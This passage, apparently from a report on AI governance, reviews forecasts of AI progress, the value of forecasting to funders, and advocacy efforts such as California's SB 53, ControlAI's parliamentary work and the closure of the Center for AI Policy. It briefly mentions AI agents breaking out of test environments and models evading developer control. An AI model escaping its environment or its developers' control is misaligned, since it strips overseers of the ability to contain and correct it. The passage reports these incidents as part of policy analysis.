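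The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the extended trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which favours simple rules. Anyone who commissions a forecast should therefore ask for the trend line first, because it costs almost nothing to produce.

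People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

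| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
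| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue miss is the most interesting, because even people who expected very fast progress guessed too low by almost half. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, which was at the high end of the growth they expected, would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents were also surprised by how much AI could help with dangerous biology or chemistry. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", and it did.

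The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the median survey respondent expected human-level AI in 2030 and was about right on benchmarks. Respondents who expected it after 2030 did just as well, so the results give little reason to prefer either date. The 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January, covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its organisers can't score it fully until the year is over.

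Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, according to Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, with forecasts that were somewhat too high for benchmark progress and far too low for revenue. About a month after making forecasts for 2026, Cotra already thought the software forecasts were much too conservative.

*AI 2027*, the scenario described in the previous section, shows a similar split. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%. They were grading their own work, and the February figure depended on how they combined the predictions, since a simple average over individual predictions gave 75%. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It had the largest AI company earning $38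 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But this forecast assumed the least change from the past, so its success is weak evidence of skill.

Forecasters have noticed their past errors in predicting AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, superforecasters' average answer had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Someone who applies the 2022 correction to a 2026 forecast, moving it earlier, may therefore be repeating an adjustment the forecasters have already made.

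A good general record is also weak evidence that forecasts in a particular area are reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

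Short-range accuracy also can't settle the argument about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate participants held no consistent view of the long-run risks. Long-run estimates can also change greatly with the format of the question. According to *A major flaw* (2025), when the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for the chance in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Scoring forecasts on benchmarks would not show which answer to use.

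### When a forecast has value

An accurate forecast can still be a waste of money if nobody would act differently because of it. Suppose a funder can pay for a campaign to pass an AI testing law next year (option A) or a three-year training programme for government staff (option B). The campaign is worth more if very capable AI comes early, and the programme is worth more if it comes late. In some unit of good done, the funder estimates:

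| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: campaign | 10 | 2 |
| Option B: training | 4 | 6 |

If p is the chance that AI comes early, the expected yields are:

A = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

B = 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p

A and B yield the same when the chance of "early" is 40%, and A yields more when the chance is higher. At 50%, A yields 6 and B yields 5, so the funder chooses A.

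With perfect knowledge, the funder would choose A if AI were coming early and get 10, or choose B if it were coming late and get 6. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected yield is 8. That is 2 more than the funder can expect without the knowledge, so the funder should never pay more than 2 for any forecast. A forecast that lowers the chance of early AI from 50% to 45% is worth nothing to this decision, because A is still better (5.6 against 5.1). One that lowers it to 35% changes the choice to B and gains 0.5.

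Real forecasters are sometimes wrong. Suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether AI is coming early or late. After hearing "early", the funder puts the chance of early AI at 80% and chooses A, for 8.4. After hearing "late", the funder puts it at 20% and chooses B, for 5.6. The average is 7, so this forecaster is worth 1. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time does better than a coin toss but is worth nothing here, because hearing "late" would only lower the chance to 40%, where the two options are equally good.

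A forecast is also worth less to a funder who is already confident. If the funder starts at 90%, perfect knowledge adds only 0.4. Forecasts are most valuable to someone who is close to switching and has not yet committed the money.

The numbers in the table are also guesses, and they may deserve more attention than the date. If the campaign would yield 6 instead of 10 when AI comes early, the break-even chance rises to 67%, and a funder who sees a 50% chance of early AI should choose training. A few conversations with congressional staff about whether the campaign could succeed might then help the funder more than any forecast about AI.

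Organisations do sometimes cross such a threshold. According to *Powerful Predictions*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, moved to governance and communications because it decided in 2023 that AI was coming too soon for its technical work to succeed. The change was large, but it came from the group's own judgement about timing, so it is not evidence about the value of a commissioned forecast.

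### The dispute over funding

In 2026, a former number-one forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, argued that philanthropists should stop making forecasting a major funding priority. The critic estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, had spent close to $100 million on it, much of it on platforms, tools and tournaments. If forecasting were useful, the critic expected that donors would be paying teams to answer important questions and could point to decisions it had improved. Donors to other causes can count hens freed from cages or malaria deaths prevented. The critic thought forecasting persisted because it was enjoyable and had become part of the movement's culture.

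The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had affected important decisions, but that it could not describe most of them for confidentiality reasons. The head also conceded that forecasting's impact had been far smaller than its supporters had hoped, and that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI. The institute's head depends on this funding, while the critic had succeeded at forecasting and would gain status if people thought it useful. The criticism is somewhat more credible because it goes against the critic's own interest.

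Outsiders can check some of the main cases in the reply more fully than others. One public study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), collects forecasts of how AI will affect the American economy.

| Case | What is public | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A funder's call for better AI benchmarks | The funder's announcement cites the 2022 tournament | Whether it would have made the call anyway |
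| AI companies' policies on safeguards for more capable models | The institute's statement that it informed decisions | Which companies, which decisions and what changed |
| Interest from senior US national security officials | The research on how well AI can forecast | Whether officials did anything with it |
| Forecasts of AI's economic effects | The study by Karger and colleagues | Whether an agency changed a plan or an estimate |

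The call for benchmarks is the best of these. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact didn't depend on those benchmarks. Both findings are reasons to pay for harder and more informative tests. The institute's head says the funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), told the institute that the tournament had played a role. Participants underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks, but the error did no harm here because a correct forecast would have made the case for new tests stronger.

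Yet anyone working with AI models could see that benchmarks were becoming too easy, so the funder might well have acted without the tournament. The funder also isn't a disinterested source, because it has commissioned research from the institute. The value of the call depends on what the new benchmarks achieved, and the reply included no estimate of that.

The confidential work on company policies could be far more valuable, but an outsider should give it little weight, because "informed a decision" can mean anything from a footnote to a reversal and doesn't show whether the decision improved. One critic of the reply noted that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%, and worried that such advice could have weakened the companies' policies. The institute's head answered that its company work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks,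 on which superforecasters and specialists have largely agreed. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because both groups can be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI mentions a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks.

Uses of trend research are easier to trace than uses of polled forecasts. *Powerful Predictions* found three explicit references to Epoch AI's work in policy documents: a British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the EU's questions and answers on general-purpose AI models, and a Dutch government paper on generative AI. The EU reference suggests that Epoch AI's research may have influenced the AI Act's compute threshold. Three references are limited evidence, and a reference shows only that an official knew about the work. But they may be a reason to prefer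 forecasting projects that also produce data, which officials can use even if they ignore the forecast.

For a donor to AI safety, the right test seems to be whether the next $1 million would do more good if spent on forecasting than on drafting legislation or testing models. The critic's comparison with malaria nets is too demanding in one respect, because no research organisation can count its results so directly. The institute's head replied that policy think tanks and public data projects were a better comparison. That is fairer, but it sets an uncertain standard, since the same reply called most evaluations of think tanks disappointing. Another participant noticed that nearly all the examples in the reply concerned AI and concluded that forecasting should compete with the rest of the AI safety budget.

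Spending $100 million on forecasting would break even if the forecasts made $1 billion of other spending 10% more effective, or $10 billion 1% more effective. The institute's head argued that philanthropists and governments are spending many billions on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a small share on better information. The critic distrusted arguments that multiply a small percentage by a large number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Both are right, so the case for funding forecasting needs evidence about particular decisions.

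The institute has shared its confidential cases with its funders and asked them to judge the value of the work, but funders who have already paid for it have a reason to judge it favorably. They could instead pay a reviewer with no stake in forecasting to read the cases, interview the decision-makers and publish a count of how many decisions changed, without revealing the cases themselves. For new projects, funders could ask the intended users to write down in advance what they plan to do and which forecasts would change their plans.

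On the public evidence, the critic is right that $100 million should have produced more visible results. The case for funding more general-purpose platforms is weak, particularly now that commercial prediction markets have raised billions of dollars. Stopping all funding would go too far, because some forecasting takes very little time. One organiser logged 18 hours setting up the 2026 AI survey, and others probably added 20 to 60. Even so, that organiser considered it a borderline use of time.

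### Forecasts that answer someone else's question

Governments and companies have known for years how to produce well-calibrated forecasts, yet few use them much. Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. One explanation is that people in power dislike having their errors recorded. An objection that also circulated in 2026 is that forecasts usually arrive after the decision-maker has settled what matters, and answer a question somebody else chose.

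Even an accurate forecast may not help much with a decision. During the bidding war for the media company Warner, prediction markets offered odds on who would win. A large shareholder such as BlackRock cared more about how each outcome would affect the share price and the rest of the industry, so a perfect forecast of the winner would have left most of its problem unsolved. Dominic Cummings, who advised the British prime minister during the pandemic, reportedly found explanations of how the situation worked more useful than forecasts. Such an explanation is more likely than a predicted number of cases to suggest what to do.

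On this view, *AI 2027* reached millions of people because it showed them how events could fit together, which a list of probabilities would not have done. Proponents of the objection also want decision-makers to help build the model themselves. They would start with the choices and causes that matter to the decision-maker, and only then ask forecasters for numbers.

This explains why a good forecast gets ignored, but a decision-maker can also be badly wrong about the situation. A minister who is certain that AI progress has stalled won't ask when AI will automate research. Forecasters can help by looking for the questions whose answers would matter most. In a method the Forecasting Research Institute calls conditional trees, experts name events that would change their view of a larger question, and researchers calculate how much they expect each answer to change that view. The method has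 the same weakness as the payoff table, because an event can change an expert's mind a great deal without changing what the minister should do. The minister or an adviser therefore has to take part.

Senator Cantwell's staff would probably find it more useful to forecast whether AI companies would comply with testing standards backed only by civil penalties than to forecast when AGI will arrive, because the answer on compliance could change a clause they have yet to write.

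### What cheap AI forecasts would change

Until recently, a funder with a question of that kind had to pay a team of superforecasters thousands of dollars and wait weeks for an answer. AI forecasters can now answer much faster. They are usually models such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software that takes them through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

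AI models are roughly as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie on its standard test, and Wilson's December results also show no reliable gap. AI also reached this level early. In an institute survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to pull ahead by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), which disputes the institute's summary of superforecasters' views. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a commercial interest in the matter. Results on questions that already have answers deserve more suspicion, as *AI forecasting in 2026* argues, because a model may have picked up the answer from its training data or a web page.

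If forecasts cost almost nothing, a question in the payoff example is worth asking even if the answer has only a small chance of changing the choice. Staff could ask about every version of a clause and upload confidential drafts, if their security rules allow it. Scoring would also improve, because an AI system can answer thousands of questions, so Ben's 340 would no longer be an obstacle.

Policy questions are harder than the ones AI has done well on. They are usually conditional, such as what will happen if Congress passes a certain law. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year ago. Experts think it has improved since but is still behind superforecasters.

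A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose AI incidents are more likely in 2028 if Congress passes a testing law in 2027. The law might cause incidents, but more probably Congress would pass it because incidents had already begun. To tell these explanations apart, a forecaster has to compare futures that are alike except for the law. Ten yes-or-no background facts produce 1,024 combinations, which are far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. Nobody can rerun history to check the results, so the institute is testing the approach on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and continue.

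For AI governance, the greatest weakness of AI forecasters is that they have also underestimated AI. Leading human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2026. A thousand forecasts with the same bias would be no better than one. Publishing AI forecasts beside human ones, as Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does for questions outside AI, at least lets readers see where they differ and which turn out more accurate. Until AI forecasters have a better record on AI itself, a policy team would do well to use them for questions about votes, budgets and court cases, and to check any date for a new AI capability against the measured trend.

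## Getting governments to act

Even a policy team with a sound forecast and a well-drafted clause needs somebody in office to use them, and most research is never used. *RCC EIPM pathfinding paper* (2025), from a UK Foreign Office research site, gives some reasons. Researchers often don't design their work with policy in mind. Officials have little time, may lack the expertise to interpret research, and often have no incentive to use it. They also change jobs frequently, so an advocate may have to start again with a successor.

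### From a finding to a law

The first step is a meeting. The director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that lobbied Congress until 2025, estimated that an average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A half-hour meeting would use all of that time, so it helps to bring a single request.

One meeting rarely changes much. Even the long doorstep conversations that Kalla and Broockman tested moved attitudes only slightly. Advocates therefore go back several times and try to get others to raise the same point independently. Repeating someone else's finding earns a researcher little credit, but it is useful in advocacy because an aide is more likely to take a point seriously after hearing it from three unconnected people.

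An interested office then needs legislative text. CAIP persuaded offices to accept its edits to three draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. A sponsor then has to introduce the text. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, helped draft it. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by May, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

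A coalition shows other legislators that supporting a measure is safe. Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign for a British climate law in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. The Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the launch. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, and most of the public already accepted that climate change was a problem.

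After legislators pass a law, someone has to enforce it. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the European Commission couldn't enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Companies can use this kind of gap to comply or to lobby for a delay.

### How far policymakers have got

An essay that circulated in 2026 argued that the main obstacle to AI safety policy is what people in power believe. Its author runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, and advised readers to discount the argument for that reason.

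The essay sorts policymakers into levels. Those at Level 0 have at least discussed AI that surpasses people and escapes their control. Nobody has raised the idea with those below Level 0, so they haven't rejected it. The author places at least a third of the policymakers met at international forums below Level 0. Forty members of Congress had discussed the subject in public, which the essay counts as Level 0 or 1, and their number was doubling about every five and a half months. Only about three had reached Level 3, including Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders, who had introduced bills.

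If that doubling continued, half of Congress would have discussed the subject by late 2027. The number of members sponsoring bills is a better measure of progress, though, because giving an interview involves little effort or risk, while sponsoring a bill takes staff time and may offend donors.

Another problem with the levels is that officials can support a measure that reduces a risk without believing in the risk. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to slow China, and a senator could vote for AI audits because of what chatbots have told teenagers. The essay replies that a measure adopted without its rationale is easily abandoned, because nobody will defend it once it becomes inconvenient. That seems right for an international agreement that has to last decades. It matters less for a reporting requirement, which an agency can keep enforcing after legislators have lost interest.

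### Comparing the means

The author puts the people who matter at between 100 and 1,000. There are several ways to reach them:

| Means | Cost | Access | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing legislators | About three full-time staff for ControlAI's British campaign | Good with backbenchers, poor with ministers | 125 signatures in 16 months, two Lords debates and an amendment |
| Working inside government | Years of a career, under whichever party wins | Daily contact with people who decide | Parts of the 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act |
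| Public campaigns and protest | Anything from a mailing list to hundreds of staff | Indirect, through constituents and the press | Perhaps 5 to 10 British signatures from over 10,000 emails |
| Election spending | More than $100 million for one industry network at its launch | Candidates who want the money or fear it | Hard to separate from everything else that decides a race |
| Responding to consultations | Usually a few days' writing | Open to almost anyone | Rarely traceable |

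ControlAI's British campaign has the most detailed figures. Its staff began emailing parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts. By May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed a statement that calls superintelligence a national security threat and asks for binding regulation. Just under half of those they met who weren't already supporters went on to sign. Three people working for 16 months comes to 48 person-months, or about eight working days per signature. Counting all 9 to 15 employees raises the figure to five to eight weeks per signature, but many of them were working on other countries or on the media.

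lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and found its recruitment among the fastest. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of its staff helped to found, and the post declares this conflict of interest. The comparison is useful for judging how quickly a small team can collect names. It can't show that the names will produce a law, and the Big Ask, which did produce one, took far more people.

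There are signs that British MPs want more than a statement. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's AI safeguards. Such a power is close to what Sobel's amendment proposed. But the committee also cited recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, which would have worried MPs even without ControlAI's involvement.

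People working inside government have influenced AI rules. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety advocates within regulatory bodies with the testing and transparency duties in the AI Act. It also counts President Biden's executive order and the UK's AI Security Institute among the successes of this approach. President Trump then revoked the order, which is a good argument for putting rules in statutes. A government adviser also can't campaign publicly for a measure the minister opposes.

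Public campaigns cost little per message. By early 2026, people had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. In Britain, however, it took between 1,000 and 2,000 emails to gain one signature. The effects of protest are harder to measure. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand home insulation, was unpopular and said that it had failed. Yet Transformer reports that the research group Social Change Lab credits it with raising the profile of insulation so much that more moderate groups won policy changes. AI protests have been much smaller, so it would be rash to expect the same effect.

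The AI industry began spending on elections early and on a large scale. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, among others, launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour its agenda and oppose those who don't. Even if such spending decides no race, it can lead a legislator to drop a bill for fear of becoming the next target, an effect that election results wouldn't show.

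Responding to a consultation takes less effort than the other routes. The United Nations received 1,534 submissions for its Global Dialogue on AI governance. Fewer than 1% discussed extinction or anything comparable, and around 7% raised loss of control more broadly. A submission on these subjects would therefore stand out, but officials may treat an unusual concern as a fringe one. Submissions are most promising when officials have asked a narrow question, such as where to set the threshold in the November chip rule.

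### Who gets the meetings

AI companies have far better access to ministers than people who want them regulated. In British disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry and about one with the advocacy group ControlAI. The department responsible for AI policy held 8.7 meetings with industry for each one with a non-industry group. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

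The pattern in Brussels was similar. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

Ministers have good reasons to meet companies whose products they may regulate, and some companies may have asked for rules. The British comparison is also uneven, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. But the government writes most of the bills that pass in Britain, so 125 supporters in the various parliaments may influence legislation less than a few meetings with the right minister.

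### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's AI legislation is an example of every step, including a failure and a second attempt. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent investors opposed it. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

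The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that it covered models based on size and cost, though a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. At the same time, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on what to do. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

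The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and in July he expanded it to follow these recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it in September. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European commitments. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

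| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety plans | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | The largest developers must publish one and follow it |
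| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | A share of the cost of training the model, starting at 10% | $1 million per violation |
| Employees who raise concerns | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers that exceed its compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The dangers it lists include a model evading its developer's control. The companies must also submit summaries to the state of the risks from models they use internally.

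The advocates gave up the provisions that would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, and kept those that require it to tell the public and the state what it is doing. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company subject to the strictest duties. But a company that violates its published safety plan now also breaks the law, and California has a first set of rules that it can amend.

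This is also one of the clearest cases of research influencing a law, because Governor Newsom requested the report and Wiener's amendments followed it within weeks. Much of the report's influence came from Newsom having appointed the experts who wrote it. He could hardly dismiss their advice, though he could easily have ignored the same recommendations from Encode. SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, also deserves some of the credit, because without it there would probably have been no expert group.

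### ControlAI in the Canadian Parliament

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, wrote in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group's work "led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence" in Canada. This claim can be partly checked against the transcripts that Canada's Parliament publishes.

The hearings came from a motion on 17 September 2025, when Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics to study AI and how to regulate it (*Evidence of meeting #3*). He spoke of a race to superintelligence and quoted the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company leaders said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other members wanted to cover biased algorithms and shops that use personal data to set prices online, and the chair wanted a focus on privacy. The committee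 agreed to the motion by consensus after about 20 minutes.

Nobody in that discussion mentioned ControlAI. The dates are barely consistent with its account. lgonza wrote in May 2026 that ControlAI's one employee in Canada, the AI researcher Samuel Buteau, had been meeting lawmakers for about nine months, which means he started around August 2025, a few weeks before the motion. Thériault may have been one of the first people Buteau briefed. The quotation doesn't confirm the account, because the 2023 statement is famous and Thériault could have found it anywhere. ControlAI could strengthen its claim by publishing the date of its first meeting with Thériault.

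The witness lists are better evidence of influence on what the committee heard. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour testified on 1 December for Conjecture, an AI safety company. The committee's *Evidence* (2025) shows that Leahy disclosed he was an adviser to ControlAI and Alfour disclosed he had helped found it. Miotti testified on 26 January 2026. The *Evidence of meeting #25* then lists the AI researcher David Krueger and two representatives of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the same risks. But the committee might have invited several of these people anyway. Krueger, for example, teaches in Montreal and started the 2023 statement.

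Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating an international ban on it, and prevent anyone from developing it in Canada. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal member, called the testimony "very disturbing" and asked whether global rules would help. Another member worried that Canada would fall behind if it were the only country to stop.

ControlAI then looked for supporters beyond the committee, and reports that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. According to AI Governance Tracker, more than 30 backed a statement calling for an international ban. That is a lower proportion than in Britain, but the Canadian statement goes further. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists one MP as signing on behalf of all the Bloc's MPs, so the total depends on whether that signature is counted as one supporter or as all of them.

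The government has moved less. In September, AI minister Evan Solomon didn't directly answer when asked whether AI poses an existential risk (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Leahy's first request was for public recognition of that risk. Canada has given its AI Safety Institute $50 million, and Prime Minister Mark Carney wants an international "technology stability board" like the one that monitors the financial system. Neither is a ban, and the government didn't need ControlAI's prompting for either.

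*MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) found interest across parties in a permanent committee on AI, where advocates could make their case after the current studies end. The record so far supports a modest version of ControlAI's claim. With one employee in the country, the group got its argument before four parliamentary committees and won some public supporters. There is no proof that it caused the first study, and its work has not led to any law.

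### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

CAIP took a similar message to Congress. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. It also endorsed about a dozen bills and wrote a model law under which independent auditors would evaluate advanced AI before the government licensed it. CAIP closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money.

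A former employee who published an account of the closure admitted that nobody really knows how much this achieved. The account's best evidence of impact is the three accepted edits, or one for every 135 meetings. Some of the other meetings may have made aides more receptive to the next group, or they may have had no effect. CAIP also endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman who later questioned AI companies about their security commitments in language close to CAIP's own. The similarity may reflect CAIP's influence, but such phrases are common in Washington.

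The former employee first blamed funders' reluctance to pay for advocacy but, after talking to people who knew the funders, gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding team members left early. Some funders also feared that a clumsy advocacy group would make AI a partisan issue or use up legislators' patience.

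American tax law makes such groups harder to fund, however good they are. Donors can't deduct gifts to an organisation whose main activity is lobbying, and many foundations can't give to one at all. A research institute faces neither problem. CAIP's failure is therefore weak evidence of whether its strategy would have worked. It does show that an advocacy group needs a few donors committed for several years, because the group loses its relationships with congressional offices when the staff who built them leave.

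### Congress in December 2026

None of the three proposals for a federal AI regulator had become law by the start of December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, but it is only a discussion draft and has one Republican backer.

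Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill that would ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

Measured against the steps above, people who want federal regulation have bill text and sponsors but not yet a coalition that can win a vote. Outsiders have influenced some of the wording, as AVERI's comments on the FRONTIER Act suggest. Their role in getting the bills written is less clear, since the sponsors had also seen a summer of security incidents and heard the heads of the largest AI companies call for a slowdown. A better test will come in 2027, when the sponsors have to reintroduce their bills and find Republicans to join them.

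### Whether to name extinction

Advocates disagree about how frankly to talk to officials. Some tell a legislator in the first meeting that AI could kill everyone. Others begin with cyberattacks or fraud and mention extinction later, if at all.

ControlAI's results are the main evidence for speaking frankly about extinction. Its British statement mentions extinction in the first sentence, and about half of the legislators it met who weren't already convinced still signed. Its witnesses also raised extinction with the Canadian committee, whose members responded with serious questions. This is good evidence against the view that legislators stop listening whenever extinction is mentioned. But legislators who agree to meet ControlAI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore its emails, and a backbencher risks less by signing than a minister would.

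Those who favour frankness also argue that caution hides how many people are worried. About ten organisations once sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no specific risk, although most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The drafters feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. One advocate, who wrote the essay on political will, refused to sign it and sent a separate submission that named the risks. Such silence can sustain itself. Krueger told Canadian MPs, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that AI researchers had long treated extinction as taboo and feared for their careers if they discussed it.

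There is also evidence for the cautious side. The essay concedes that international institutions invite groups partly because they seem neutral, and that open advocates can make only limited progress there. After this year's AI summit in Delhi, the policy analyst Dean Ball reported that diplomats considered talk of very powerful AI impolite and somewhat discrediting because they associated it with American companies. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "Hoax". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the conference where Solomon spoke that percentages for extinction are guesses presented as measurements. Gomez has a commercial interest in light regulation, but his criticism is fair because experts' estimates vary widely.

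Some of these objections are more about the messenger or the numbers than the subject. Ball also changed some minds in Delhi with a report in hand, and an advocate can explain how people might lose control of AI without giving a percentage. California's SB 53 offers a compromise. It covers models that evade control but defines a catastrophe by deaths and damage that a court can count. Sobel has used both approaches. The amendment tabled in March treats superintelligence as a threat to national security. In September, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a new law and a single AI regulator to protect people's rights.

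On this evidence, talking frankly about extinction works well enough with individual legislators that advocates shouldn't avoid it out of habit. The evidence for ministers and diplomats is mostly anecdotal, and it may be wiser to start with a risk they already accept. Groups that brief many offices could test which opening works better by randomly choosing which offices hear about extinction first, then comparing how many agree to a second meeting and how many later sponsor or support a bill.

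## Influencing AI companies directly

Until Congress passes one of these bills, executives will largely decide how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it. Employees and outsiders can influence those decisions if the company would lose something by ignoring their requests or gain something by agreeing to them.

### What the company stands to lose

| Means | What the company can lose or gain | What weakens the pressure |
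|---|---|---|
| A policy or other non-research job | One person's work and advice | Managers can overrule or replace one person |
| Collective employee action | Staff whom rivals would gladly hire | Signing a letter is not a threat to leave |
| Outside evaluation | Credibility, and early warning of faults | The company decides what evaluators see |
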